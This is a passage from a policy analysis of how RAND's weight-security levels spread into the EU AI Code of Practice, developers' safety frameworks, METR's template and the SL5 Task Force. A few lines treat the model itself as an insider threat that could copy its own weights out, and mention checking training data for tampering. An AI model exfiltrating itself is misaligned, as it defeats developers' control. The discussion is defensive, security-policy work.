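A company that committed to defending only against opportunistic criminals and employees without access to the weights would arguably satisfy the wording of Measure 6.1, because its goal would cover some non-state outsiders and some insiders. The same commitment would have failed the third draft's test for both outsiders and insiders.

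In May 2025, two months before the final Code appeared, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders covered by its ASL-3 standard in exactly the way the example describes. Anthropic's Security Goal under the Code may be broader than ASL-3, but the text of Measure 6.1 alone would not require it to be.

Other parts of the Code discourage companies from setting a weak goal. A company may proceed with a model only if it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and it must justify that judgement in detail to the AI Office. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but CSET points out that it must define them in advance, so it cannot quietly lower them just before a release. The recitals, reproduced in the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), state that appropriate measures will often mean adopting "at least the state of the art".

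A company's choice of security goal determines what its protections are tested against. Appendix 4 requires companies to obtain assurance that their protections meet the goal, for instance by staging attacks. A company that promises to stop only opportunists can therefore get good results from testers who imitate opportunists, even if more capable attackers could get through.

The final Code could be stricter than SL3 about state attackers. A company has to include any attackers it expects, and it is hard to see how the developer of a model that could automate AI research could say it expects no interest from foreign governments. Anthropic recommends that the industry meet SL4 at a threshold it says it has itself reached, so it would struggle to argue to the AI Office that it doesn't expect attacks from states. The third draft already mentioned higher goals such as SL4 and SL5, but the final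 Code ties the duty to each company's own situation. This suits the few companies that states most want to steal from, but the loss of a fixed minimum matters more for the rest.

### The protections compared with SL3

Appendix 4 is closer to RAND's list than Measure 6.1 is to RAND's goal. It covers most of the subjects on the list but includes almost none of the numbers.

| RAND's measure at SL3 | Appendix 4 of the final Code |
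|---|---|
| Interfaces that make the weights hard to copy | Hardened interfaces, for example with limits on the rate of output |
| At most 100, 50 and 20 people with different kinds of direct access | A limit on the number of people with unhardened access, but no figure |
| Weights in a few central places, on machines with no other use | A register of every place that holds a copy, but no limit on how many there are |
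| Background checks on all employees, and screening every six months for those with access | Background checks on people who have or might get access, but no repeat screening |
| Critical security updates within two or seven days | "Regular" updates |
| Sweeps for intruders and unauthorised devices | Regular inspections for both |
| Test attacks by an elite outside team with the code and employee credentials | Frequent test attacks "as appropriate" |
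| A security team of at least 24 people or 5 percent of staff | A security team, but no size |
| Two people approve changes to sensitive code | Absent |
| Two independent security layers | Absent |
| Suppliers with sensitive access match the company's own security | Absent |

Appendix 4 also goes beyond SL3 in places. It includes confidential computing "as appropriate" and periodic tests of employees' integrity, both of which RAND introduces at SL4. It treats the model as a possible insider threat, so companies must run models in sealed-off environments to keep them from copying themselves out. They must also check training data for signs of tampering.

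The result resembles Google's Security Level 2+ but is closer to SL3, because it includes hardened interfaces and a limit on direct access, which Google's examples for 2+ lack. A company that followed Appendix 4 would therefore protect itself against some insiders that its Security Goal left out.

The missing numbers make Appendix 4 easier to satisfy on paper. A company could cut the number of people able to read the weights directly from 900 to 800 and say that it had limited access. The AI Office could object that 800 is still far too many, but it would have to justify that judgment itself. Under the second draft, it could have cited RAND's figure of 20 people with permission to copy the weights, at least as evidence of what SL3 normally involves.

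### What the companies asked for

Google and Microsoft lobbied against the second draft's security rules, and their papers are in Germany's public lobbying register. The three papers discussed here object to the detailed measures that accompanied SL3, but none of them mentions SL3 or asks for a lower RAND level.

The longest argument is in *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which presents shared feedback from model providers that it does not list. Two Lobbyregister entries, *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2025) and *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), show that Google Germany filed the paper and sent it to the German digital ministry on 25 February 2025, two weeks before the Code's third draft came out.

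The providers called the security commitment "overly prescriptive", said it relied on untested controls, and wanted the drafters to delete two groups of measures entirely: those on stored weights and those on access to them. They gave several reasons:

- Existing law already protects intellectual property, including weights. If it falls short, legislators should update it.
- Revealing where a company stores its weights could help attackers.
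- The measures suit developers of open models poorly.
- Terms such as "algorithmic insights" and "non-controlled devices" are unclear.
- Rules should set outcomes. A company should not have to keep weights on dedicated machines if it can protect them in another way.

The argument from intellectual property is weak. Intellectual property law lets a company sue a thief, but a criminal group abroad is unlikely to appear in court, and a judgment would not retrieve the weights. The law also treats theft as a loss to the owner, while the AI Act addresses harm to everyone else.

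The point about locations is partly a misreading. The draft asked companies to keep a register of where the weights were, but not to publish it. Another measure limited what they had to disclose about their security.

The argument for requiring outcomes rather than methods is much better, since a rule about dedicated machines could become obsolete or fit one company's systems badly. But it supports keeping the SL3 goal, which is itself an outcome. A company that wants to choose its own methods should be content with a rule that specifies only which attackers it must stop. The third draft moved toward such a rule when it replaced RAND's benchmark with RAND's goal.

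Microsoft made the same argument more briefly in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*. It wanted "risk-based and outcome-oriented security measures" and asked the drafters to defer to technical standards where feasible, giving eight examples from bodies such as ISO and NIST. The draft already named several of these, including NIST SP 800-171, as standards that companies' measures should match. Microsoft wanted the standards to supply the details instead of the Code's own lists.

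Microsoft's response to the third draft, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, does not object to the SL3 goal. Its only request about the security commitment was to merge it with overlapping ones. Its main complaints concerned outside assessments of models, reporting and the list of risks. According to the Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2026), Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the two papers to the economics ministry in February and April 2025. The second paper suggests that at least one large developer could accept SL3 as a goal. Microsoft's own framework, as revised in February 2026, sets almost the same goal for high-risk models.

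### What the companies got

Several of the changes between the second draft and the final Code match the providers' joint paper closely.

| What the providers objected to | Second draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| A rule to store weights on dedicated machines | Included | Gone |
| The term "algorithmic insights" | Companies protect these along with the weights | Appendix 4's rules on storage and access cover only the model's parameters |
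| The term "non-controlled devices" | Alerts if someone copies weights to them | The same rule for "unmanaged devices" |
| Confidential computing "once available and practical" | Included | Included "as appropriate" |
| All the measures on stored weights and access | Included | Most remain, with more flexible wording |

The match doesn't prove that this paper caused the changes. The drafters received 336 survey responses to the second draft and more feedback on the third, and other respondents may have made the same points. The companies did not get the rules on weights deleted, and in one respect these rules became stricter. The second draft called only for "regular" checks of who has access, while the final Code requires them at least every six months.

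The final Code is also more lenient about outside scrutiny than the second draft, which required frequent security reviews by an accredited third party. The final version requires regular outside reviews "as appropriate", to validate the protections if the company's own expertise is inadequate, but a large developer is likely to consider its own expertise adequate.

The companies had asked for fixed outcomes and a free choice of methods. The final Code instead keeps a list of methods, though it allows substitutes, and lets each company define the outcome.

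### Why the drafters may have dropped SL3

The clearest argument for the floor came from the drafters, who had judged SL3 appropriate in December 2024 and kept a version of it in March. They have not given a specific reason for removing it. Their statement on the final Code, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, mentions only "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", and these remarks concern the whole chapter.

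However, the drafters gave a clue in the same statement, where they said they had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations might soon cover far more than the most advanced models, with estimates of hundreds within a few years. Requiring SL3 of a dozen leading developers is reasonable. Requiring it for hundreds of models, many of them mediocre, would be expensive and protect little of value. The drafters had also committed to proportionality, by which they meant stricter rules for greater risks, and a single minimum for every model fits that principle badly.

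This would be a better reason for a narrower minimum than for no minimum. The exemption for models weaker than public ones already excludes most mediocre models, so an SL3 minimum would have applied mainly to models that could do something no downloadable model could, and stealing those does the most damage. The drafters could also have tied SL3 to particular dangerous capabilities, as Google and Microsoft do. Either version would have left companies free to choose their methods and given the AI Office a fixed standard for comparing them.

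A fair argument against making SL3 the minimum is that companies that needed protection against states might have treated it as a target and stopped there. The final wording requires them to consider who would want their models. Whether they do so honestly depends largely on the regulator.

### What the AI Office can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. By early December, the AI Office did not appear to have published a decision or guidance on how strong a Security Goal has to be. Four months is a short time for a first case, and the AI Office could also press a company privately.

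Enforcement depends more on officials' judgement than it would have under the third draft. An official enforcing SL3 would have needed to show that a company fell short of a known level. Under the final Code, the official must first show that the company chose the wrong attackers to defend against, which takes expertise in both security and AI. The drafters urged the Commission to supply that expertise by assigning 100 people to the AI Office's safety unit and 200 to the AI Act as a whole. They also recommended that the AI Office issue continuing guidance on how to comply. Guidance that a frontier model's Security Goal should normally be at least as strong as SL3 would restore much of what the final Code dropped, without changing its text.

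The AI Office receives the full reports, redacted only where national security law requires it, but outsiders have little chance to judge for themselves. CSET notes that companies need to publish only summaries, and only in limited circumstances. OpenAI's public summary for the Code, for example, does not specify which outside attackers its security should stop. xAI's June 2026 framework does name kinds of attacker, under the Code's term "Security Goal".

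### Britain and California

The UK government has taken a different approach. It said it would take its code of practice for the cyber security of AI to ETSI, a European standards body, as the basis for a global standard on "baseline" requirements for AI models and systems. A baseline for AI in general has to be achievable for a small firm with a customer service chatbot, so it is unlikely to include the measures RAND recommends at SL3. Such a standard could still affect the use of RAND's scale in the EU, because a company can cite any relevant international standard when it reports how its protections compare with outside guidance.

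California's Senate Bill 53 could also give RAND's levels legal weight, because it requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a developer promised to meet SL3 without exceptions, the state could enforce that promise. Google and Anthropic have made no such promise. They recommend RAND's levels to the industry but do not commit to reaching them. Microsoft makes a firmer commitment on high-risk models, but does not mention a RAND level in it.

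## How research groups and industry bodies passed the levels on

Direct testimony supports two of the routes by which the levels spread. RAND's authors advised Anthropic on its first safety framework, and the policy director of METR, which helps many developers write such documents, has called RAND's report very influential on them. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, has mostly pointed to other standards. Several groups now want to make SL5 achievable, but Google and Anthropic, the two developers that name RAND levels in their frameworks, go no higher than SL4.

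Shared contacts are easy to find in such a small field, so they are weak evidence on their own. A developer's statement about where its wording came from would be better evidence, as would a phrase it could only have taken from one source.

### The security chiefs RAND consulted

RAND thanks 18 experts by name, without giving their employers. Others it consulted chose to stay anonymous. Three of the 18 worked for companies that later used the levels. Jason Clinton was Anthropic's security chief. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists Vijay Bolina and Phil Venables as former chief information security officers of Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, respectively. It gives no dates, so they may not have held those posts when RAND consulted them.

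Anthropic said in 2023 that RAND's authors had advised it on its ASL-3 measures, which makes Anthropic's framework the best-documented case of consultation affecting a framework. Google does not appear to have made a similar statement. In May 2024, about two weeks before RAND announced the final report, Google compared its own tiers with the levels in RAND's interim report, which had been public since 2023. It could have done this without speaking to RAND. Bolina's involvement may have made the scale more familiar inside Google, or given colleagues more confidence in it, but the framework's wording doesn't depend on that involvement.

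Being named in the acknowledgments also does not commit an expert's employer to anything. RAND notes that not all the experts support all its conclusions and that their institutions may hold different views. A year after the report named Clinton, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard to cover fewer insiders than SL3.

Some of the experts RAND consulted are anonymous, which makes it harder to judge how consultation affected adoption. If RAND had named them all, it would be possible to check whether the companies it consulted were more likely to adopt its levels than the ones it didn't. Without those names, readers can't rule out that a company that ignores the levels helped to write them.

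Contact with these groups did not always lead a developer to use RAND's levels. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, for contributing to their draft standard, which takes its central term from RAND. Yet OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published two months later, names no RAND level.

### METR's advice to developers

In his talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director told an audience of security researchers that RAND's report had been "very influential on a lot of the company's policies" (Painter, 2025). This is the most direct testimony about RAND's wider influence, and he was well placed to know because METR advises many companies on these policies.

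He also described how the influence might work. In his experience, the companies already have deep expertise in information security and rarely ask METR why a policy should contain particular measures. They mostly want to know what other companies have committed to. An adviser who answers that question can spread a term without promoting it. For example, a developer that asks what its competitors have written about theft will hear about SL3 if some of them use it.

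Painter did not name a company that had changed its text this way, or say that METR had recommended RAND's levels. Whether "a lot" is accurate also depends on what counts as influence. Four of the eleven developers graded earlier name the levels or cite the report. Counting xAI and G42 would make it six, but those two could have got the idea of ranking attackers from ordinary security practice.

Painter says METR formulated the idea of safety frameworks in early 2023 with input from advisers including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whom RAND also thanks in its report. Christiano therefore contributed to both the idea of safety frameworks and the security levels that some frameworks now use. This helps explain why the two fit together so well, but it doesn't show that he put the levels into anyone's framework.

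METR's published comparisons could also have spread the levels, since they quote different companies' security commitments side by side. Version 3.1 of Google's framework links to METR's index of safety policies. But the comparisons cannot have introduced Google to the scale, because Google was already using it in May 2024 and METR published its first comparison that August. METR could, however, have passed on what it learned from Google's framework to developers that had not yet written their own.

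Painter's summary of SL3 left out half of RAND's goal. He described the level as security strong enough to deter hacking groups that don't work for a state, but didn't mention insiders. He was giving a quick overview and said he was not a security expert, but the press reports of December 2026 described SL3 in the same way. A developer that learned about the level from such summaries might reasonably think that keeping out these groups was enough.

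### METR's template before and after the final EU Code

METR also wrote a template, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, that a developer could turn into its own framework. The first version, from April 2025, drew mainly on the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice, which still had SL3 as a minimum. METR gave up its copyright and released editable versions in English, French and Chinese, with blanks for the developer to fill in.

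The final Code dropped the SL3 minimum in July. METR's revision of 13 August, again called *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), dropped it too.

| | April 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for all models covered | "at least the RAND SL3 security goal" | None; the developer names the attackers it will defend against |
| Role of RAND's levels in the general rules | SL3 as the floor, with SL4 or SL5 where appropriate | SL3 and SL4 as examples of best practice |
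| Models covered by the security rules | Those comparable to the leading models of the top 5 to 15 companies | Those at least as capable as every model with public weights |
| Cyberattack threshold | SL3 | SL3 |
| Chemical and biological weapons threshold | SL3 | SL3 |
| Automated AI research threshold | SL4 or higher | SL3 "or higher", with protection against insiders and the model itself |
| Independent checks on high-stakes decisions | Required | Outside assessment "may inform decisions" |

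METR kept SL3 as an example of what a developer might promise for particular dangerous capabilities, although the Code no longer mentioned it. Such a promise is close to the narrower minimum the EU's drafters could have chosen. METR said that the Code did not prescribe these thresholds and that the protections might not be sufficient.

The weaker requirement for automated research partly reflects a lower threshold. In April, a model crossed the threshold if it roughly doubled the growth in effective computing power, a measure that combines hardware with better algorithms, or if it could cheaply replace entry-level researchers. From August, a model only had to double the speed of researchers' work, or complete half of the realistic machine learning projects that take an expert at least eight hours. A model could therefore reach the new threshold sooner, when its theft would do less damage.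 But METR no longer gave an example of the security needed later, when a model could automate most of the research. A developer that copied the August text without adding a higher threshold would have required only SL3 where the April text called for SL4.

The weapons threshold became stricter in practice. METR now presumed that a model had crossed the threshold if the model performed about as well on biology tests as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The example framework thus called for SL3 for models like those already on the market. Less than six weeks later, Google published version 3.0 of its own framework, which still recommended SL2 for its weapons threshold.

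METR clearly took the SL3 minimum from the third draft, which it named as its main source. It is much less clear whether any developer then copied the template. The "Security Goal" in xAI's framework of June 2026 is much like the one in METR's August text, but METR took the term and most of the categories from the final Code, and xAI could have done the same. Only a shared feature that METR had added, such as the eight-hour test for automated research, would show that METR was xAI's source.

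By November 2025, METR's template, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, was mainly a guide to meeting legal requirements. That month's version added material for California's Senate Bill 53 and marked which passages came from the Code, which from the California law and which from neither. METR wrote that the text did not represent its recommendations "absent regulatory requirements" and that it did not believe the framework would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

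### The Frontier Model Forum's different vocabulary

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It would have been the obvious place for them to agree on a common scale for the security of model weights.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* appeared on 31 July 2024, two months after RAND's final report. The Forum based it on member companies' published information and discussions with their security experts. Several of its recommendations resemble RAND's:

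- encrypt weights wherever the company stores or sends them
- require two or more administrators to cooperate on security-critical tasks
- monitor employees' behaviour for anomalies
- give people and programs only the access they need
- stage attacks to test the defences

Yet the Forum mentions neither RAND nor its levels. It refers companies to ISO 27001, SOC 2 and several NIST publications, none of which ranks AI companies by the attackers they can stop. The Forum called its recommendations a starting point and a baseline, so it may have considered RAND's higher levels too ambitious for a first brief.

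The Frontier Model Forum promised a series on securing frontier AI, but its later reports mostly deal with other subjects. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) covers safeguards in and around a model, such as training it to refuse requests, and explicitly leaves out organisational security. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) discusses thresholds for what attackers could do with a model, not for what it would take to steal one. It also notes that companies have little agreement on what counts as security "best practice" and may need to agree on what "state of the art" means. This refers to the defences of potential victims of attacks that use a model, but the same disagreement affects the defences of the companies that build the models.

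The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists 2026 briefs on adversarial distillation and on security for AI agents, but no title about security levels for model weights. Members may still discuss the subject in private. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement under which they exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A company could learn from these exchanges which attacks to expect without gaining a reason to adopt RAND's vocabulary.

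Only three of the six companies name RAND's levels or cite its report in their frameworks. If the Forum had been an important channel for the scale, its members' frameworks would probably be more alike. OpenAI's framework is closest to the Forum's 2024 brief, since both rely on ISO 27001 and SOC 2. That similarity could be a coincidence, because large business customers often ask their suppliers for such certificates.

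### Irregular and the funding of RAND's report

Dan Lahav was the only person from outside RAND who co-wrote its final report. RAND lists him under Pattern Labs, Irregular's former name. Irregular presents the report on its website as help for developers' security teams. Two Irregular staff members, chief technology officer Omer Nevo and Gil Gekker, chief of staff to the chief executive, are also in the SL5 draft's acknowledgments.

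Lahav is chief executive of a company that works on AI security. The company stands to gain if developers believe they need more security, and a well-known scale that he helped write is good publicity for it. This interest is relevant when weighing the report's more demanding recommendations. But the report had five other authors and relied heavily on outside experts, so Lahav could hardly have set the levels to suit his business. Anthropic's framework is the only one with a documented link to him. In 2023, Anthropic named him as one of the people behind the framework's summaries of security measures, but did not say in that passage whether it was also a customer of his company.

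METR has a smaller connection to the firm. Both the April and August versions of its template cite a Pattern Labs article about when a model should refuse requests about cybersecurity. METR cites RAND's report separately for the levels.

Unnamed donors funded the 2024 report. A later RAND report from the same research centre lists Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, among its supporters and says that donors have no influence over findings. This does not show that Open Philanthropy funded the 2024 report. Even if it did, its funding could explain how RAND had the resources to build the scale, but not why Google chose to use it.

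### The campaign for SL5

Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, has since argued for a national effort to make SL5 possible. (He is not Irregular's Omer Nevo.) *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which he wrote for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, calls for the United States to develop the necessary tools over two to three years, so that companies or the government can use them quickly if a model turns out to need them. It does not ask developers to adopt SL5 immediately.

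In the version published by IFP, he argues that companies will not do this alone, because they bear only part of the harm and fear falling behind their competitors. Nevo therefore assigns most of the work to government:

- The research agency DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and prove that code behaves as intended.
- Intelligence agencies would attack important AI systems every quarter, using undisclosed software flaws, break-ins and insiders' credentials.
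- The defence or energy department would first build small secure sites that can run models but not train them.
- If those worked, the government would build full-scale SL5 data centres for tens of billions of dollars and own them, while private partners helped operate them.

Nevo also criticised Google DeepMind's framework for planning only SL2 for models that could help cause mass casualties, arguing that this would not stop criminal syndicates or insiders. Google moved to 2+ in April 2026, which addresses almost exactly that gap.

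That is the closest match between advocacy and a later change in a framework, but it does not prove that the advocacy caused the change. Anyone who compared SL2 with SL3 in RAND's report would have found the same gap. Google may also have acted on its own security team's advice, or because its models had become more capable. Nevo similarly complained that OpenAI had made no concrete security commitments, even for models that could increase biological or chemical terrorism. OpenAI later published a list of controls but did not specify a RAND level.

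### From a goal to a written standard

The SL5 Task Force, a project of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, is trying to turn RAND's highest security level into detailed requirements. It was founded in March 2025, and that May its co-leader, Thiergart (2025), wrote in *Security* that around 40 people were working on it "quietly". The institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* puts the number at about 50, and by March 2026 the technical side alone had 100 people. Members include security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre companies. The group wants American developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

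Thiergart and colleagues, who wrote its first draft, credit RAND with the term and use RAND's OC5 as their main threat. But the draft covers more than RAND's level does.

| | RAND's SL5 | The Task Force's draft |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Model weights | Weights, research, software, and models' inputs and outputs |
| Against what | Theft | Theft, tampering and disruption |
| AI models as a threat | Not an attacker class | An insider threat, but with no specific measures yet |
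| Where the weights are | In an isolated network, or in devices that cannot release them | In "Weight Enclaves" inside an isolated network, each in a single facility |
| Large transfers | Up to 50 GB a month from the isolated network, with several people's approval | On encrypted physical media if they exceed an enclave's hardware limit |
| Form | Guidance for security teams | Additions and changes to NIST SP 800-53, a US catalogue of security controls |

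The last row matters most for the scale's future. Many organisations with high security needs already use NIST's catalogue, so they could see what SL5 would add to their existing controls. An assessor could also check the controls one by one, which is much easier than judging whether security "could plausibly thwart" a top-priority state operation.

The draft concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Developers would have to persuade chip makers to add protections while a new processor is still being designed. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell processors still depends on the security of another chip, and that commercial products generally do not claim to resist physical attacks. They leave open whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attacks by a state. If not, developers might have to give up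 training one model across several data centres. Private background checks may also not be enough to find spies, in which case the government would have to help.

The draft's acknowledgments list four people from Anthropic, Stuckey of OpenAI, and several former Google staff. Anthropic's plan for "moonshot" security research, published a month before the draft, sounds much like the Task Force's work, and the same people may have discussed both. But Anthropic does not mention SL5 in connection with the plan, and the reference to SL4 in its policy could have come directly from RAND's report.

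The draft disagrees with Google's and Anthropic's frameworks. Its primary use case is a company close to fully automating AI research, and both frameworks recommend SL4 at that point. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that, on the current path, developers would probably automate AI research before they reached SL5. That warning looks sound, because Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for automated research, and the Task Force's target date is at least a year away.

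RAND is also working on a standard, for the lower level SL3. The agenda for a workshop on data centre security by NIST (2026) included talks by RAND's Jair Aguirre, titled "RAND SL3 Standard", by Thiergart on SL5, and by a member of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation on a framework for AI data centre security. NIST was willing to hear these proposals but may not adopt any of them.

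If NIST adopted a standard based on SL3, the levels would have a new way into safety frameworks. As METR notes in its template, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they approach incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices. A developer could still decline to follow the NIST standard, but it would find it much harder to leave the subject out of its framework.

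## Why developers settled on an outside scale

When RAND published its final report in 2024, security teams already had several established standards, but most mainly test how an organisation manages security, not which attackers it can stop. The industrial standard IEC 62443 does grade security by attacker, though its requirements are for factories and power plants. These limits largely explain why a developer looking for a scale would choose RAND's.

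Most developers have not borrowed an outside scale, and of the eleven graded earlier, only Google and Anthropic name RAND levels. The best explanation for their choice is that they wanted a level they could recommend to the whole industry, although there is little evidence of their motives.

### A criminal syndicate under five standards

Suppose ten experienced criminals have six months and $1 million to steal a model's weights. The developer can show an outsider, such as an insurer, any of the following.

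| What the developer shows | What the outsider learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 certificate | The company has a working system for assessing and managing security risks | Whether it planned for such a syndicate, and how much risk it accepted |
| SOC 2 Type II report | The controls the company described worked over several months | Whether those controls are enough |
| Assessment against the high set of controls in NIST SP 800-53 | The company has a long list of controls, meant for systems whose failure would do severe harm | Which attackers the controls would stop |
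| IEC 62443, level 3 | The system should withstand skilled attackers with moderate resources | Whether $1 million is "moderate", and whether the level covers secrecy |
| A claim to meet RAND's SL3 | The company says it can probably stop this syndicate, and insiders too | Whether the claim is true |

A company that seeks an ISO 27001 certificate decides which risks it can accept and which parts of the business the certificate covers. It could hold a valid certificate for its customer service while storing its model weights on research machines that the certificate doesn't cover.

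NIST leaves less for the company to decide because it publishes ready-made sets of controls for low, moderate and high impact. An organisation chooses a set based on how much harm a breach would do. Model weights that could help someone build a weapon clearly need the high-impact set, but so might the system that controls a city's water supply, which attracts different attackers.

RAND built several of these standards into its benchmarks, so developers did not have to choose between them and RAND's scale. SL4, for example, includes FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security baseline for cloud services that handle unclassified data. RAND also matched SL1 to SL4 with the four stages of a US government model for "zero trust" networks, which check every request, even those from inside the network. A security team that knew the older standards would have recognised much of RAND's list.

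### The industrial standard that already graded attackers

The International Society of Automation (ISA) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly develop IEC 62443. ISA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems* defines four levels by the attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation. The last column below shows an inferred match with RAND's classes.

| IEC 62443 level | What the system should withstand | Nearest RAND class |
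|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Casual or coincidental violation" | None |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means, low resources, general skills and low motivation | OC1 or OC2 |
| 3 | Deliberate attacks with sophisticated means, moderate resources, knowledge of control systems and moderate motivation | OC3 |
| 4 | As level 3, but with extended resources and high motivation | OC4 or OC5 |

The levels have the same abbreviations as RAND's, SL1 to SL4. RAND cited the standard as an example of a narrow-field framework that favours concrete requirements over flexibility.

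The requirements of ISA/IEC 62443 suit a power plant better than an AI company. ISA explains that an attack on an industrial system can kill people or damage the environment, whereas an attack on ordinary computers mainly causes losses of money and privacy. A plant operator therefore cares most about keeping the machinery working safely, while confidentiality matters most for model weights. IEC describes a plant's security level as seven separate scores, such as (3,3,3,1,2,1,3). In this example, the fourth score, for data confidentiality, is only 1, although four of the others are 3.

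Google borrowed only the descriptions of attackers from RAND's scale and ignored the requirements. A developer could have done the same with IEC 62443, but its descriptions are less useful because they don't put figures on "moderate" resources and they assume attackers who understand control systems. RAND gives figures and distinguishes a state's routine operations from its top-priority ones.

IEC 62443, an older standard, is better than RAND's scale in one important respect. It distinguishes the level an operator is aiming for, the level a product is capable of, and the level a finished installation has achieved. Google and Anthropic have published target levels for the industry, but neither has published the level it has achieved itself. Outside bodies can certify products against IEC 62443, but as of June 2025, ISA had not yet released the part of the standard for rating a site in operation,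 which is the rating outsiders most want.

### Fit with capability thresholds

RAND designed its levels partly for use in developers' safety frameworks. It noted in 2024 that developers often defined their security tiers by the type of attacker each should stop, but had no concrete plans for the security measures needed. It offered its levels as "a rough blueprint".

Capability thresholds require a security scale with several levels, which ISO 27001 and SOC 2 do not have. A company that already holds both can't promise a higher level of either for next year's model. NIST's sets of controls do have levels, but a developer may need the highest one before its models become much more dangerous.

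If this fit were the main reason for adoption, developers with capability thresholds would use RAND's scale and the others would not. The table combines the earlier grades with METR's December 2025 list of which frameworks have thresholds.

| | Names a RAND level or cites the report | Describes similar attackers | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has capability thresholds | Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Magic | xAI, G42 | OpenAI, Meta, Amazon |
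| No capability thresholds | None | None | Cohere, Naver |

The pattern is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence with so few companies. If thresholds made no difference, there would still be a 38 percent chance that all four users of RAND's work would fall in the top row, because nine of the eleven companies are there.

OpenAI is the clearest example of a developer whose safety framework doesn't depend on RAND's levels. It credits METR's proposal for such policies as an influence, and its *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model above the "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, lists only security controls as the response when a model reaches that threshold for speeding up AI research. A scale of attackers would be especially useful there, but OpenAI relies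 on a list of security practices instead.

Developers also don't need RAND's scale to describe attackers. Microsoft, xAI and G42 describe them in their own words, as Anthropic does for ASL-3. The fit helps explain why many frameworks mention attackers, but it doesn't explain why two of them name RAND's levels.

### No other scale for stolen weights

A developer that wants an outside scale for security against the theft of model weights has few to choose from. If that is why developers adopted RAND's levels, we would expect them to use the levels even where they fit badly, and to use other standards where those fit well.

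In 2024, Google used a public scheme for software supply chains to specify how it would document a model's origin. For AI research, it uses RAND's levels "at present" because they are "the most useful reference in this area", although it admits that RAND did not design them for that case. This appears to be the only direct explanation either company has given for using the scale. The admission makes the explanation credible, and "at present" suggests that Google would consider something better.

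The shortage explains well why developers chose RAND's levels over IEC 62443. But a developer can always describe its security in its own words. An outsider would learn almost as much from Microsoft's promise of protection against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" if it made no reference to RAND.

### Asking everyone to meet the same level

An outside scale works better than a developer's own terms for making requests of other companies. If Google had asked the industry to adopt one of its own tiers, competitors would have had to accept a definition that Google wrote and could change. A scale from a nonprofit avoids this problem. If this explanation is right, developers would use RAND's levels in requests to the industry but could keep their own terms for commitments they make alone.

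Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) fits this prediction closely. Anthropic uses its own term, ASL-3, for the protections it plans to maintain whatever other developers do, and uses RAND's SL4 only in its recommendations for the industry. Williams and Freund trace the SL4 recommendation back to what Anthropic had called its "ASL-4 security standard" in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic switched to RAND's label when the standard changed from its own commitment to a recommendation for the whole industry.

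Google also recommends its levels to the whole field and says they will be "of limited social utility" unless everyone applies them. None of the other nine developers appears to recommend a level of weight security for the industry in its framework. So the only two companies that seem to make such recommendations are also the two that name RAND's levels. If the two traits were unrelated, the chance of this match would be 1 in 55. That overstates the evidence, because anyone who compares two companies with nine others will find several traits that only those two share.

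Two facts count against this explanation. Google compared its own tiers with RAND's in May 2024, before it recommended a level for any threshold, so its first use of the scale must have had another purpose. The joint paper that Google Germany filed on the EU's December 2024 draft also did not mention SL3, even though the draft would have required Google's competitors to meet it. Google may have disliked the draft's broad scope, but a company that mainly wanted its competitors to match a RAND level would still have had reason to support keeping SL3.

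### Regulators, imitation and shared contacts

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations in the same field become similar for three main reasons. Governments and others they depend on pressure them, they copy organisations that seem successful when they are unsure what to do, and their staff share training and professional networks. Each reason would leave a different pattern in the developers' frameworks.

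**Pressure from regulators** explains the timing poorly. If it were the reason, RAND's levels should be most common in documents written for regulators, and most attractive to developers while a draft law or code required them. But Google first referred to the levels seven months before SL3 appeared in a draft of the EU Code, and Anthropic began recommending SL4 seven months after the final Code dropped the SL3 minimum.

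The documents are even harder to reconcile with the idea that developers adopted RAND's scale to meet legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices "align with emerging legal requirements", and the security chapter relies on ISO standards and SOC 2. Anthropic names SL4 in its voluntary policy and says it will cover any further or different legal requirements in separate documents.

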